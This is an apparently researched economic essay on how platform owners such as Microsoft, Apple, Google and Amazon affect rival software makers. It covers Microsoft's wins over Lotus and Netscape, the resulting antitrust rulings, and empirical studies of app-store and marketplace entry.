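Microsoft took much larger markets from Lotus and WordPerfect without absorbing their applications into the operating system, because it sold its own separately from Windows. PC office software brought in about $2.6 billion in 1991, when Lotus 1-2-3 was the leading spreadsheet and WordPerfect the leading word processor. By the end of 1998 Microsoft dominated the market with Excel, Word and the Office suite that contained both. Excel's list price was about $500, roughly the same as 1-2-3's.

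Lotus had won its market in much the same way. It introduced 1-2-3 in January 1983, and by October the program was outselling VisiCalc, the original spreadsheet. Revenue at VisiCalc's publisher peaked at $40 million that year, and by 1985 the publisher was no longer an independent company.

*Major Markets*, a chapter in a 1999 book about Microsoft by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, reports that Lotus 1-2-3 won only one magazine comparison in ten years. Microsoft had a Windows version of Excel in 1987, though few people used Windows before version 3.0 came out in 1990. Lotus meanwhile divided its programmers among several versions for MS-DOS, one for OS/2 (IBM's unsuccessful rival to Windows), and an inventive new spreadsheet for the NeXT, a computer that few people could afford. Excel also dominated on Apple's Macintosh, where Microsoft did not own the operating system.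 This is good evidence that Excel could win without help from Windows.

Owning the operating system did help Microsoft, though. It received between $10 and $50 for every PC sold with MS-DOS, and Campbell-Kelly notes that it used this income to develop and buy new products. In 1995 it released Windows 95 and Office 95 together, while its competitors were slow to adapt their programs to the new system. *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, which analyzed spreadsheet prices from 1987 to 1992, found that popularity helped too, as a larger installed base significantly raised a product's price. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that network effects decided the outcome, because strong ones should have made Excel's share jump once it passed some threshold, but it rose fairly steadily.

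Selling the programs as a suite gave Microsoft another advantage. Gandal, Markovich and Riordan (2012), in *Ain't it "Suite"?*, estimated demand from sales of Windows office programs between 1992 and 1998, then simulated the market with and without suites. They found that people who valued spreadsheets highly also tended to value word processors highly. With preferences like these, introducing a suite raised profits by 75 to 80%, mostly by attracting people who would otherwise have bought nothing. When Microsoft was the only firm with a suite, it took customers from Lotus and WordPerfect, but consumers as a group were still better off.

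In office software, Lotus and WordPerfect lost their profits and the platform owner, Microsoft, gained, although spreadsheets and word processors never became part of Windows. If Microsoft had included Excel in Windows for free, Lotus would probably have lost its customers even faster. But Microsoft would have had to recover the money by charging more for Windows, including to people who never used a spreadsheet.

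### What happened to prices

Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that customers benefited from Microsoft's success. In ten kinds of software where Microsoft competed, prices fell by an average of 65% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 15% in five kinds where it did not, according to The Register's *MS pushes prices down, not up, claims study* (1999). Word processor prices fell from $168 in 1986 to $130 in 1992, while WordPerfect was still a major competitor, and then to $46 in 1997. The average price makers received for a spreadsheet fell by more than 80% between 1988 and 1997, to about $50.

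The Register objected that much of the fall came from selling programs in bundles. A copy of Word sold in Office lowers the average price, but a customer who wanted only Word could hardly have bought it for $46. The comparison between categories has another weakness, because Microsoft chose which ones to enter. It may have picked large, growing markets where competition would have cut prices anyway.

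Spreadsheets were getting cheaper before Excel took over. Mayo and Young (1993), in *Product Strategies for Packaged Software*, found that prices adjusted for inflation and quality fell by an average of 10.4% a year between 1985 and 1992, or by more than half in total, and Lotus led the market for most of that time. Competition was still pushing prices down in 1996, when Lotus and Corel, by then the owner of WordPerfect, made some headway with their own suites and Microsoft cut prices in response. It is hard to tell how much of the total fall was due to Microsoft, but at least until 1997 its growing dominance did not make office software more expensive.

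### Programs that stayed separate

Many valuable programs never became part of an operating system. Architects and engineers kept buying AutoCAD from Autodesk, and designers kept buying Photoshop from Adobe. Large companies bought databases from Oracle and business systems from SAP. By the early 2000s, SAP's R/3 software handled the back-office work of half of the world's top 500 companies. In *Not Only Microsoft*, Campbell-Kelly (2001) blames an obsession with Microsoft and its founder for the relative obscurity of PC software firms that stayed hugely successful.

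Operating system vendors gain most from absorbing functions that nearly all users want, and most PC buyers don't need software for designing buildings or running a multinational company's accounts. When Microsoft wanted to compete in databases, it sold one as a separate product.

This doesn't explain Quicken, a program for managing household finances, which could appeal to almost any PC owner. Microsoft sold a competitor called Money and promoted it heavily, but Quicken stayed well ahead for years. Microsoft then tried and failed to buy Quicken's maker, Intuit, for $2.2 billion. It stopped selling Money in 2009, and Quicken is still on the market.

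Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to quality. As the Independent Institute describes their account, Microsoft won markets where its products were better, such as spreadsheets, and lost those where they were not, such as financial software. Households with years of records in Quicken also had good reason to keep using it. Whatever the reason, Microsoft's money and control of Windows weren't enough to win a market it clearly wanted.

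### The selection problem

The best-known absorbed products include Stacker, Netscape's browser and Watson, a Macintosh program whose functions Apple copied in Sherlock. Even an accurate list of such products is a poor guide to how often absorption happens, because people compile these lists by looking at what operating systems contain and remembering who used to sell it. This method leaves out products that were not absorbed, such as AutoCAD and Quicken, and programs that failed for other reasons. To estimate the risk, one would have to trace what became of all the products on sale in a given year.

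According to Campbell-Kelly, some 35,000 software products were competing for space in computer stores in 1983, and a typical store could stock about 200. About 300 were word processors for IBM-compatible PCs. Judging roughly from these figures, most of these products must have disappeared for reasons unrelated to Microsoft.

The five best-selling business programs that year were WordStar, VisiCalc, SuperCalc, PFS:File and dBase II. By 1990 only dBase was still a market leader, but none of the other four had lost its place to a feature of MS-DOS or Windows. WordStar lost to WordPerfect, for example, and VisiCalc to 1-2-3. This is a very small sample, and all five were full applications. The five best-selling utilities of 1990 would probably show much more absorption.

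Microsoft had 8.3% of the world software market in 1992, behind IBM with 31.9% and Fujitsu with 9.9%. Those shares imply a total of about $35.6 billion. Stac's 1993 revenue of $37 million was about 0.1% of that. A review in *History of the software industry* (Alberts, van den Bogaard and colleagues, 2005) puts Microsoft's share at only about 10% a decade later and attributes the company's rise to Office. That slightly overstates Office's role, since Microsoft already had most of that share by 1992, but Office was a much bigger business than any of the absorbed utilities in the table.

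But revenue shares can understate absorption. If Microsoft gives away a function that used to earn another firm $30 million a year, those sales disappear from the industry total and nothing replaces them. A small share of sales means that Microsoft wasn't collecting most of the industry's revenue, but it doesn't measure how much revenue Microsoft had destroyed.

Sales figures also leave out software that computer users write for themselves. In an interview with the Dutch magazine Computable, Campbell-Kelly estimated that users such as scientists, banks and government offices write about two-thirds of all code. When an operating system takes over some of that work, no software company loses a sale.

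## What did Microsoft gain by winning the browser market?

Microsoft's managers believed that Netscape's web browser could weaken the company's hold on the operating system market. Stacker and Norton Utilities needed an operating system to run on and could not have done this. Microsoft gave away its own browser, built it into Windows and took most of the browser market within a few years. Its methods led to an antitrust trial, so a great deal is known about what it did and what it hoped to gain.

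### Why Microsoft feared Netscape

Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994 and soon had far more users than any other browser maker. The fullest account of Microsoft's response is the *Findings of Fact* issued in 1999 by Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Jackson found that Windows owed its strength to the programs written for it. Windows ran more than 70,000 applications, compared with about 12,000 for Apple's Macintosh and 2,500 for IBM's OS/2 at its peak. Buyers preferred a system with many programs, and developers preferred to write for a system with many users. This network effect, which Jackson called the applications barrier to entry, left even a good, cheap rival with little chance.

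Navigator offered a way around the barrier. It ran on more than fifteen operating systems and had its own APIs, which other programs could use. It also came with Java, a programming system from Sun Microsystems meant to let the same program run on any computer. A calendar program that relied only on Navigator and Java would work equally well on Windows, a Macintosh or some new system with no programs of its own. People could install Navigator without giving up Windows, so it could gain users in a way that OS/2 could not. If enough good programs worked like this, buyers could choose an operating system on price and quality alone. In May 1995 Bill Gates warned his executives that Netscape's strategy was to "commoditize the underlying operating system."

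This was still a distant prospect, since Navigator and Java together gave developers fewer than 1,000 functions to call, while Windows 98 had nearly 10,000. Microsoft was acting against a product that might one day help a rival platform, as in Carlton and Waldman's theory of tying.

Microsoft first tried to reach an agreement with Netscape. At a meeting in June 1995, its managers proposed that Netscape build on the internet functions in Windows 95 instead of offering developers its own. Under the proposal, Netscape could keep the browser market on other systems. Netscape's chief executive, James Barksdale, asked who would decide where the platform ended and applications began, and where that line would be. The managers replied that Microsoft would put most of the current browser's functions into Windows, perhaps leaving Netscape the outer shell that users saw. They said Microsoft and its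 partners settled the line together. Netscape turned the offer down. Microsoft then waited until late October to give Netscape technical information it needed, and Navigator for Windows 95 missed most of the holiday season.

### How Microsoft won

Microsoft had planned to sell its browser, Internet Explorer, in an add-on pack for Windows 95. It gave the browser away instead, although Netscape was charging internet providers $15 to $20 a copy for its browser, Navigator. According to the District Court, Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on development and $30 million on marketing, and the team grew from five or six developers in early 1995 to over a thousand in 1999. The first version was clearly worse than Navigator, but by late 1996 the average user could see little difference.

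Microsoft's managers didn't expect a good, free browser to be enough to beat Netscape. In December 1996 one of them, James Allchin, pointed out that Netscape had 80% of the market and that people rarely change products they are used to. "We must leverage Windows more," he wrote. Windows 98 therefore had no command for removing Internet Explorer, and sometimes opened it even when the user had chosen another browser. Microsoft also put browsing code in the same files as essential system code, so deleting those files would have crippled Windows.

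Most people used whichever browser came with their computer or their internet subscription, so Microsoft set out to control which browser came with each. It forbade PC makers to remove the Internet Explorer icon or to promote other browsers when a customer first turned on a new machine. When Compaq, its biggest customer, replaced the icon with one that led to Navigator, Microsoft threatened to cancel Compaq's Windows license. Compaq put the icon back within weeks. It later agreed to promote only Internet Explorer, and Microsoft guaranteed it a lower price for Windows than any other PC maker paid. IBM, which kept installing Navigator, paid more for Windows.

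PC makers were free to add Navigator alongside Internet Explorer, but beginners confused by two browsers might call the helpline, and three calls could wipe out the profit on a PC. In January 1998 a Microsoft executive reported that Navigator came with only four of the sixty product lines sold by the fifteen major makers.

Microsoft made a similar deal with AOL, the largest internet provider. In March 1996 it agreed to put AOL's software in a folder on the Windows desktop, and AOL agreed to supply other browsers to no more than 15% of its subscribers. The desktop placement helped AOL compete with Microsoft's own online service, MSN. Gates acknowledged that Microsoft could have sold the space to the highest bidder or kept it for its own services, but he thought the browser fight mattered more.

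Microsoft pressured Apple by threatening to stop making Office for the Macintosh, and in August 1997 Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers. Putting Internet Explorer on Macintoshes couldn't have increased demand for Windows, so the deal is some of the best evidence that Microsoft's aim was to stop Navigator from becoming the standard.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Who measured it |
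|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Over 80% | About 5% | Microsoft |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge, an advertising firm |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |

An economist testifying for Microsoft cited a survey in which Navigator's share held steady during 1997. Jackson rejected it because many respondents had misunderstood the questions, and because Microsoft had relied on other figures in its own planning. Because the web was growing so quickly, Navigator's users in the United States still rose from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998. But Netscape could no longer charge for Navigator and made it free in January 1998. That November, the company agreed to sell itself to AOL for stock worth about $4.2 billion.

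Jackson concluded that including the browser in Windows probably helped Microsoft but would not have been enough on its own. Without the other restrictions, PC makers could have gone on meeting the demand for Navigator, and bundling had no effect on what internet providers distributed. Microsoft's managers had predicted the same, which supports his conclusion. But Microsoft improved the browser, bundled it and restricted its distributors over the same few years, so nobody can isolate the effect of each. In *All the Facts That Fit*, David S. Evans complained that the findings were full of strong opinions and lacked a comprehensive economic analysis.

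### What the appeals court allowed

In June 2000 Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into one company for operating systems and another for applications. The D.C. Circuit threw out that order in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), partly because Jackson had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. But the appeals judges found no evidence of actual bias and upheld the central conclusion that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

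The judges examined each practice in turn. The government first had to show that a practice harmed competition, not just Netscape. Microsoft could then offer a justification, and the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

| What Microsoft did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gave internet providers the browser free and paid them for converting users | Lawful | Attractive prices are normally a form of competition |
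| Stopped PC makers from removing icons or changing the first startup | Unlawful | This kept rival browsers off new PCs without a good reason |
| Stopped PC makers from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop | Lawful | A replacement would drastically alter Microsoft's copyrighted work |
| Left the browser off the list of programs that users could remove | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no justification |
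| Mixed browser code with system code | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no justification |
| Sometimes overrode the user's choice of browser | No liability | Microsoft gave technical reasons, which the government did not rebut |
| Made exclusive deals with internet providers | Unlawful | The deals covered 14 of the 15 largest in North America |

Microsoft could legally give away its own version of another firm's product, even though it was a monopolist. It broke the law mainly by making it hard for other companies to offer the original.

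The government had also accused Microsoft of tying the browser to Windows. If a firm had market power and the two products were separate, American courts usually condemned tying without asking whether it did more harm than good. To decide whether products were separate, they asked whether customers wanted to buy them separately. The appeals court thought this a poor test for new combinations of software. Before anyone combines two products, customers have to buy them separately, so the first firm to combine them would fail the test even if nearly everyone preferred the result. Word processors, for example, had absorbed separate spelling checkers. Other operating system makers also included browsers, although they had no monopoly to protect, which suggested that bundling had benefits.

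The court sent the tying claim back for a new trial, where the government would have to prove that the harm outweighed the benefits. The Justice Department dropped the claim and stopped seeking a breakup. A settlement that a judge approved in 2002 left Internet Explorer's code in Windows but let PC makers hide the browser and make another one the default. It also barred Microsoft from punishing them for doing so.

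### Windows without a media player

European regulators did make Microsoft sell a version of Windows without Windows Media Player, which competed with RealNetworks' RealPlayer. The European Commission feared that music and video companies would favor the player that came on every Windows PC, an example of what Eisenmann and colleagues would later call envelopment. In March 2004 it ordered the change and fined Microsoft €497 million for including the player in Windows and for withholding information from makers of server software. An EU court upheld the decision in 2007.

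Hardly anyone bought the new version. Microsoft reported in 2006 that distributors and shops in Europe had bought 1,787 copies, compared with about 35.5 million copies of ordinary Windows XP, a ratio of roughly one to 20,000. No PC maker had preinstalled it.

Buyers had no reason to choose the version without Microsoft's player, because Microsoft charged the same for both versions and anyone with ordinary Windows could add RealPlayer for free. These figures therefore don't show that people preferred Microsoft's player. The remedy left almost every new PC unchanged. It might have worked better if the reduced version had cost less, since a PC maker could then have saved money by choosing it and installing another player.

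For browsers, the Commission later took a different approach, requiring Microsoft from 2010 to show European users of Windows a screen offering a choice of browsers. No one had to buy an inferior product. The screen's effect is hard to judge because Google's Chrome was also gaining users quickly in countries without it. Microsoft also failed to show the screen to about 15 million people for more than a year, and the Commission fined it €561 million for this in 2013.

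### What the victory was worth

By the early 2000s Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market, but the large profits on the web went to Google from search advertising, to Amazon from shopping and later to Facebook from social networking. Their customers mostly reached them through Internet Explorer, and Microsoft collected nothing when they did. Benedict Evans, who compares today's chatbots with browsers, concludes that Microsoft's victory "turned out not to matter" because other companies created and captured the value.

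Microsoft couldn't easily have charged those companies. A website written to common standards worked in any browser, and the District Court found that most developers still wanted their sites to look good in Navigator. If Internet Explorer had blocked Google, people would have had a strong reason to install another browser. Microsoft made its own search service the default, but users could reach Google by typing a short address.

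The browser monopoly didn't last either. The D.C. Circuit had rejected the charge that Microsoft tried to monopolize browsers, partly because the government hadn't shown that anything would keep new competitors out. The judges remarked that, on the evidence presented, people might be no more reluctant to change browsers than brands of cereal. Firefox, which grew out of code Netscape had published, began taking users from Internet Explorer in 2004. Chrome, which Google released in 2008, overtook Internet Explorer in 2012 by one widely used measure. Microsoft now builds its own browser, Edge, on Chrome's open-source code.

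A browser can still be worth a lot to its owner. Evidence in a later antitrust case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mostly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, Safari. Microsoft missed some of this kind of value because it wanted the default for itself. It was also too early for much of it, because search advertising was a much smaller business when Internet Explorer was at its peak.

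Microsoft's managers hadn't expected to make money from the browser. One of them told the sales staff in 1996 that it was "a no revenue product," but that they should still worry about its market share. The District Court concluded that the browser campaign could only have been profitable if it protected Windows. The right test of the victory is therefore whether Windows earned more than it would have if Netscape had won.

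Windows would not have had to earn much more to cover the cost of the browser campaign. Four years of development and marketing at $130 million a year comes to $520 million. Microsoft also paid AOL $750 million in 2003 to settle a lawsuit over Netscape, which brings the total to about $1.3 billion. The Windows division reported an operating profit of about $13 billion in the year to June 2008, so at that rate it earned the same amount in about five weeks. The total leaves out the fees Microsoft gave up, the discounts and payments to distributors, and other legal costs. But even if the true cost was three times as high, Microsoft would have come out ahead by protecting about four months' profit.

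Windows also remained extremely profitable long after the web took off. In 2008, Google's operating profit was about $6.6 billion, roughly half that of Windows, and it did not overtake Windows until about 2012. As Evans argues, the web's new profits went to other firms, but for more than a decade Microsoft's profits from Windows were larger and well worth defending.

It is harder to show that beating Netscape protected those profits. Jackson found insufficient evidence that Navigator and Java would already have created real competition for Windows if Microsoft had left them alone. The D.C. Circuit did not require such proof. It held that nobody can reconstruct what an excluded product would have become, and that a monopolist should bear the consequences of that uncertainty. The rule is a sensible deterrent, but it means the ruling against Microsoft is not evidence that Netscape would have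 succeeded.

Chrome's success is a rough test of whether Navigator could have ended Windows's dominance. By 2012 the leading browser belonged to a powerful competitor, ran on every major system and could host programs as complex as word processors. This was close to what Gates had feared in 1995. Yet five years later Windows still ran more than four-fifths of the world's desktop and laptop computers. Phones, where Microsoft's own system failed, did more damage to its position. Navigator was much more limited than Chrome, so it probably wouldn't have quickly ended Windows's dominance either.

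The test is imperfect, because Windows had far more time to become established before Chrome arrived than before Netscape did. A strong Netscape might also have led to capable web programs several years earlier. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and didn't release another major version until 2006. Delays to the next version of Windows partly explain the gap, but it is also what one would expect from a company that had won the browser market and saw little to gain from a better web.

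Microsoft captured very little value from browsing itself, and it probably delayed a threat to Windows that was smaller than it feared. The campaign cost so little compared with Windows profits that it could still have been a good investment. Netscape suffered the lasting loss. Users got free browsers sooner but had less reason to expect improvements once Netscape was beaten.

### Did the lawsuits hold Microsoft back?

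Microsoft might have gained more if it had not been in court. In April 1998, with the government about to sue, it dropped its strictest limits on which browsers internet providers could distribute. That spring it also relaxed some of its rules for PC makers. But the District Court noted that Microsoft made these concessions only after the restrictions had already had most of their effect, and Microsoft kept its deal with AOL.

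The 2002 settlement probably mattered more, since it was in force until 2011, while Google was growing. It protected PC makers that installed rival software, including browsers that sent their users to Google. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista favored Microsoft's own file-search program, and Microsoft agreed to change Vista so that users could choose a different one. Without court supervision, Microsoft might have refused, and might have favored its own web search more aggressively.

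Gates has gone further and blamed the case for distracting him while Google's Android was winning the market for phone software. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, and it doesn't explain why Microsoft fell behind Google in search. Microsoft relied on other firms' search technology until it launched its own engine in 2005. By then, Google's annual revenue already exceeded $3 billion.

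## What happens to app makers when the platform owner enters their market?

Netscape is a single case, and Microsoft fought it much harder than platform owners usually fight an application. App stores provide more evidence because Apple and Google have entered dozens of markets on their own phone platforms, and researchers can track thousands of competing apps month by month.

Developers say that Apple has "sherlocked" a program when it builds the same function into its own software. The word dates from the case of Watson, a Macintosh program that a small firm, Karelia Software, released in 2001. Watson fetched film times, share prices and flight details from the web and showed them in one window. Its name referred to Sherlock, Apple's own search program. In 2002 Apple gave Watson a design award, then a few months later released a new version of Sherlock that did much the same and came free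 with the operating system. Karelia kept selling Watson until 2004, when Sun Microsystems bought the technology. Apple dropped Sherlock in 2007.

Rogers (2026), in *I worked with Steve Jobs at Apple*, describes later cases. Tile sold small trackers for finding lost keys. In 2021 Apple released a competing tracker, AirTag, with close links to the iPhone that Tile's products couldn't match. Life360 bought Tile that year for about $205 million, which Rogers calls a fraction of Tile's peak valuation. The password manager 1Password did better, turning to selling security software to businesses when Apple and Google began giving away password managers.

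Rogers, who helped build the first iPhone and now invests in startups, chose these cases because they were memorable, so they have the same selection problem. Nobody knows what Tile would have sold for without AirTag, either. Researchers estimate the effect of a platform owner's entry by comparing the firms it affected with similar firms it did not affect.

### Google Photos

In May 2015 Google released Photos, a free Android app for storing, sorting and editing pictures, without advance notice. It offered unlimited storage and had 100 million monthly users within five months. Jens Foerderer and colleagues treated this surprise as an experiment in *Does Platform Owner’s Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018). They tracked 6,620 apps and found that Google's entry made photography apps 9.6% more likely to receive a major update, compared with similar apps in a market Google had not entered.

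The 9.6 is in percentage points, as the 2016 draft by Foerderer and colleagues shows using a slightly different sample. Before Photos came out, roughly 1% of photography apps had a major update in a given month, so the increase raised that share to about 10%. The draft compares 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps, from three months before the release to three months after. It counts an update as major if the developer's release notes used words such as "new" or "feature".

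A tenfold rise within three months is surprisingly large. The two groups had followed almost identical trends before May, which supports the comparison. But if anything else encouraged photography apps to add features that summer, the estimate of Google's effect would include that too.

Foerderer and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that developers may have been racing to keep up with a strong new competitor. If so, users' ratings of the older apps should have fallen, and the apps whose ratings fell most should have had more updates, but neither happened. The second is an attention spillover, in which publicity for the new product makes people interested in the whole category.

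For example, suppose a million people install a photo app each month, and Google then releases one that takes a quarter of the market. If the publicity also brings in 400,000 people a month who wouldn't otherwise have looked for a photo app, the other apps get three-quarters of 1.4 million installations, or 1.05 million, which is 50,000 more than before.

The evidence for a spillover is that photography apps started to receive more reviews. In one version of the analysis, which compared apps by the same developer, photography apps were 7.1 percentage points more likely than entertainment apps to have a major update after the release. Allowing for the extra reviews cut this gap to 4.5 points, so attention might explain a little over a third of the original gap. That share could be too high, because updates can also prompt people to write reviews. In the published study, the spillover was strongest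 for larger and more diversified developers. According to Foerderer and colleagues, developers also released more new photography apps after Google's entry.

### Developers who expect a copy

Developers can also react before the platform owner enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, used Apple's behavior to predict Google's. They listed 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple began competing with developers on the iPhone. Google entered the same market on Android in 84% of these cases, and Apple had gone first in 80% of those. This means that when Apple entered a market that Google had not yet reached, Google followed about four times out of five, so Android developers had good reason to expect Google to enter after Apple did.

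Wen and Zhu studied three such markets: flashlight apps, podcast players, and apps that limit what someone can do with a phone. They compared the threatened apps with other apps in the same store categories.

| After the threat of entry increased | Change |
|---|---|
| Innovation on threatened apps | −5.1% |
| Prices of threatened apps | +1.8% |
| Updates to the same developers' other apps | +4% |
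| New apps from the same developers | +3% to +10% |

The theory of developers' incentives would predict the fall in innovation. Developers may have raised prices to earn what they could while demand lasted, but the increase was tiny, less than four cents on a $2 app.

Developers of popular apps, by contrast, increased innovation by 7.8% on the threatened apps and by 15% on their other apps. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, because a large user base makes a developer a stronger competitor if Google stays out and a more attractive acquisition target if Google enters.

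A fall in innovation isn't always a loss. Android already had many nearly identical flashlight apps, so another would have added little. Wen and Zhu suggest that the threat of Google's entry may have reduced wasted effort by pushing developers toward something new, but they consider the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

### Apple's entries

*Do App Stores Impact Competition by Entering Their Own Markets?* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) examined the launches of 30 Apple apps and 114 Google apps, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower on more than 400,000 apps. For each launch, it compared apps in the new app's store category with apps in other categories, during the month of the launch and the month after.

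| Effect on other firms' apps in the category | Apple launches | Google launches |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads worldwide | About +7% | No clear change |
| Downloads in the United States | No clear change | No clear change |
| Active users of the more popular apps | No clear change | About −5% (weak evidence) |
| Updates | Slight increase | No clear change |
| New apps per month | About +20, from an average of 75 | No clear change |

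Apple's launches appear to have helped other developers, while Google's may have taken some of their users. But Apple sorts apps into just 25 categories, and most apps in a category don't compete with each other. Apple's Podcasts, for example, belongs to Entertainment. A podcast player could have lost half its users while the category grew. Apple may also choose to enter categories that are already growing, and their growth would then look like an effect of its entry.

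*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) deals with both problems. It covers 22 markets that Apple entered between September 2016 and April 2021, ten with a separate app and twelve by building the function into the iPhone's operating system. To find the apps that really competed with Apple's, Leyden used a language model to measure how closely their descriptions matched. He compared each market with the same kind of app in Google's store. If interest in sleep trackers was rising everywhere, for example, the numbers would rise in both stores, and the comparison would remove that effect.

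Apple's entry reduced the number of new competing apps by about 22% over the next nine months, though with sampling error the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. Existing apps were no more likely to leave the store. Keeping an old app on sale costs very little, so a developer can leave it there long after it has stopped earning much.

The results from Leyden and from Jamison and colleagues may both be right. Apple's launch of a health app could draw developers into the health category while discouraging them from writing another version of the same app. Demand seems to have followed a similar pattern. Leyden used growth in the number of ratings as a rough guide to demand, and found that it increased for apps somewhat different from Apple's but not for the closest competitors, where it may have fallen. Leyden also reports that Jamison and Yu (2026), who studied narrower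 markets than the earlier study, still found a net rise in downloads of other firms' apps.

More surprisingly, established apps became less likely to be free, even though they now competed with a free product. In the July 2026 draft, the share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points where Apple built the function into the system and barely changed where it released a separate app. The drop may be due to a flaw in the data. Leyden's February draft breaks the figures down by market. In all eight markets that Apple entered up to September 2017, every established app is listed as free in the months before. In the three that it entered that September, more than half of the listings over the next nine months are for paid apps.

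The data probably contain no prices from before about September 2017, since it is unlikely that hundreds of developers who had never charged for their apps all started at once. The July draft has almost the same overall averages, so it probably has the same problem. The missing prices could also explain the gap between the two kinds of entry, because Apple mostly built functions into the system in the markets with suspicious prices. They don't affect the 22% fall in new apps, since that result doesn't depend on prices.

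Developers' responses also depend on whether they have apps on another platform. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi (2024), in *Competing with the platform*, studied Apple's entry into file management with its Files app in 2017. Developers who sold only through Apple's store worked harder on the apps that now competed with Files, while those who also had Android apps shifted their effort to Android.

### Amazon and its sellers

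Amazon sells goods on its own platform alongside other firms, which numbered more than two million by 2013. It can see which products sell well and then stock them too. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered in June 2013. By the following April, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

Amazon tended to enter the market for products with high sales and good ratings. It was less likely to enter when sellers were answering many customer questions, probably because it would have had to learn enough about the product to answer them itself. Apple, by contrast, targeted categories with dissatisfied users, little innovation and a few dominant firms when it added to the iPhone's operating system, according to research by Halckenhaeusser and colleagues (2026) cited by Leyden.

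Because Amazon chose better products, Zhu and Liu matched each one with a similar product that Amazon had not entered. By the second round, the products Amazon had entered were apparently selling more than their matches, with sales ranks 57% lower (a lower rank means higher sales). Prices were about the same, but outside sellers charged an average of $1.84 for shipping, while Amazon usually charged nothing.

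The improved rank belongs to the product, not to its original seller. Sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering a product if Amazon had started selling it, though more than 40% dropped the product within ten months whether or not Amazon did. Sellers affected by Amazon's entry also cut the total number of products they offered on the site by 24.1% compared with unaffected sellers. On average, Amazon had started selling fewer than two of the products the study tracked from each affected seller, so the size of the cut suggests that the experience discouraged sellers from expanding on the site. They may have moved some of their business to other sites, which the study didn't track.

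An Amazon seller is in a weaker position than most app makers because Amazon offers exactly the same toy or lamp that the seller does, whereas even the closest app in Leyden's study differed noticeably from Apple's. A seller with no product of its own can compete on little except price and service.

### Why the results differ

The research on Google Photos and the research on the threat of Google's entry seem to point in opposite directions. One difference is that a podcast developer who expects Google to enter has a reason to cut back but hasn't yet gained any customers from the publicity a launch would bring.

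That can't be the full explanation, though. In an earlier draft, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?*, Wen and Zhu (2016) also looked at what happened after Google entered, and found that innovation on the affected apps fell further and prices rose. The kind of app probably matters too. A photo editor's developer can respond to new attention by adding something Google lacks, such as another filter or a better way to make collages. A flashlight app's developer has little to add once the phone includes a free flashlight.

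The size of the developer may matter even more. Both studies found that more successful or larger developers responded more positively. A developer with many users can afford to improve its app and has more to lose by giving up. The average effect in a market therefore depends partly on how many of its developers are large. An average near zero could combine gains for a few large developers with losses for hundreds of small ones.

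The studies also cover different periods, with Jamison and colleagues looking at two months, Foerderer and colleagues at three and Leyden at nine. Publicity is greatest when a product launches, but if a developer decides not to build a competing app, its absence may not be noticeable for months. Short studies are therefore more likely to detect the benefits of entry than the harm.

More updates or downloads don't necessarily mean more profit. A developer may have to update an app twice as often just to keep the same customers, which raises its costs without raising its revenue. Downloads can also increase while the price people are willing to pay falls, as in an investment squeeze.

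### The missing profits

None of these studies measured how much profit app makers lost or how much of it went to the platform owner. Sensor Tower's data included each app's monthly revenue from sales and in-app purchases, but Jamison and colleagues didn't report how entry affected that revenue. The figures also excluded advertising revenue, which pays for many free apps. Zhu and Liu had no data on profit margins.

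An example shows how far apart the two amounts could be. Suppose a seller buys a toy for $14 and sells it on Amazon for $20. The buyer also pays $2 for shipping, which covers the postage. Amazon charges the seller a 15% fee, or $3, which leaves the seller with $3. Then Amazon starts buying the toy for $14 and selling it for $20 with free shipping.

| Per toy | Outside seller | Amazon sells it | Change |
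|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | $3 | $0 | −$3 |
| Amazon's profit | $3 | $4 | +$1 |
| Buyer's saving | $0 | $2 | +$2 |

The seller loses $3, but Amazon gains only $1, because it no longer collects the fee and now has to pay the postage. Amazon would gain more if it sold more toys or could buy them more cheaply. Zhu and Liu found that sales rose, but it's impossible to tell how much Amazon gained without figures for its costs.

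Apple gives up fees in the same way. If it charges developers 30% and a free feature replaces a $10 app, Apple loses $3 on each sale the feature replaces. To break even, it would have to make an extra $300 in profit on iPhones or services for every hundred sales replaced, plus the cost of building the feature. One more iPhone sale might be enough, but nobody has published an estimate of how many more iPhones Apple sells because of a feature like Translate or Measure.

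The owner's gain may also come years later. Google Photos ended unlimited free storage for new photos in June 2021, six years after its launch. People who run out of space can pay for Google One, a subscription that covers Photos, email and other files. It had 100 million subscribers by early 2024. Some presumably pay because of the photos they had built up in the free app. That revenue came too late to be measured by a study that ended in September 2015, and Google doesn't report how much comes from Photos.

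## Why did many products built on databases and clouds stay profitable?

Nearly every business application keeps its data in a database, and many run on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These suppliers could copy most of the software that depends on them. Yet many of the applications Benedict Evans called thin SQL wrappers have survived. A typical large American company uses 350 to 450 of them, according to figures Evans cited in the Stratechery interview.

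### What a business application sells

Suppose a supplier sends a hotel chain an invoice for $12,000 worth of towels. The chain's invoice program checks it against the order and the delivery record, then sends it to a manager for approval because it is over $10,000. Once the manager approves it, the program schedules the payment, passes the figures to the accounting system and keeps a record for the auditors. The database only stores and retrieves rows, in response to SQL requests that a student could learn to write in a few weeks.

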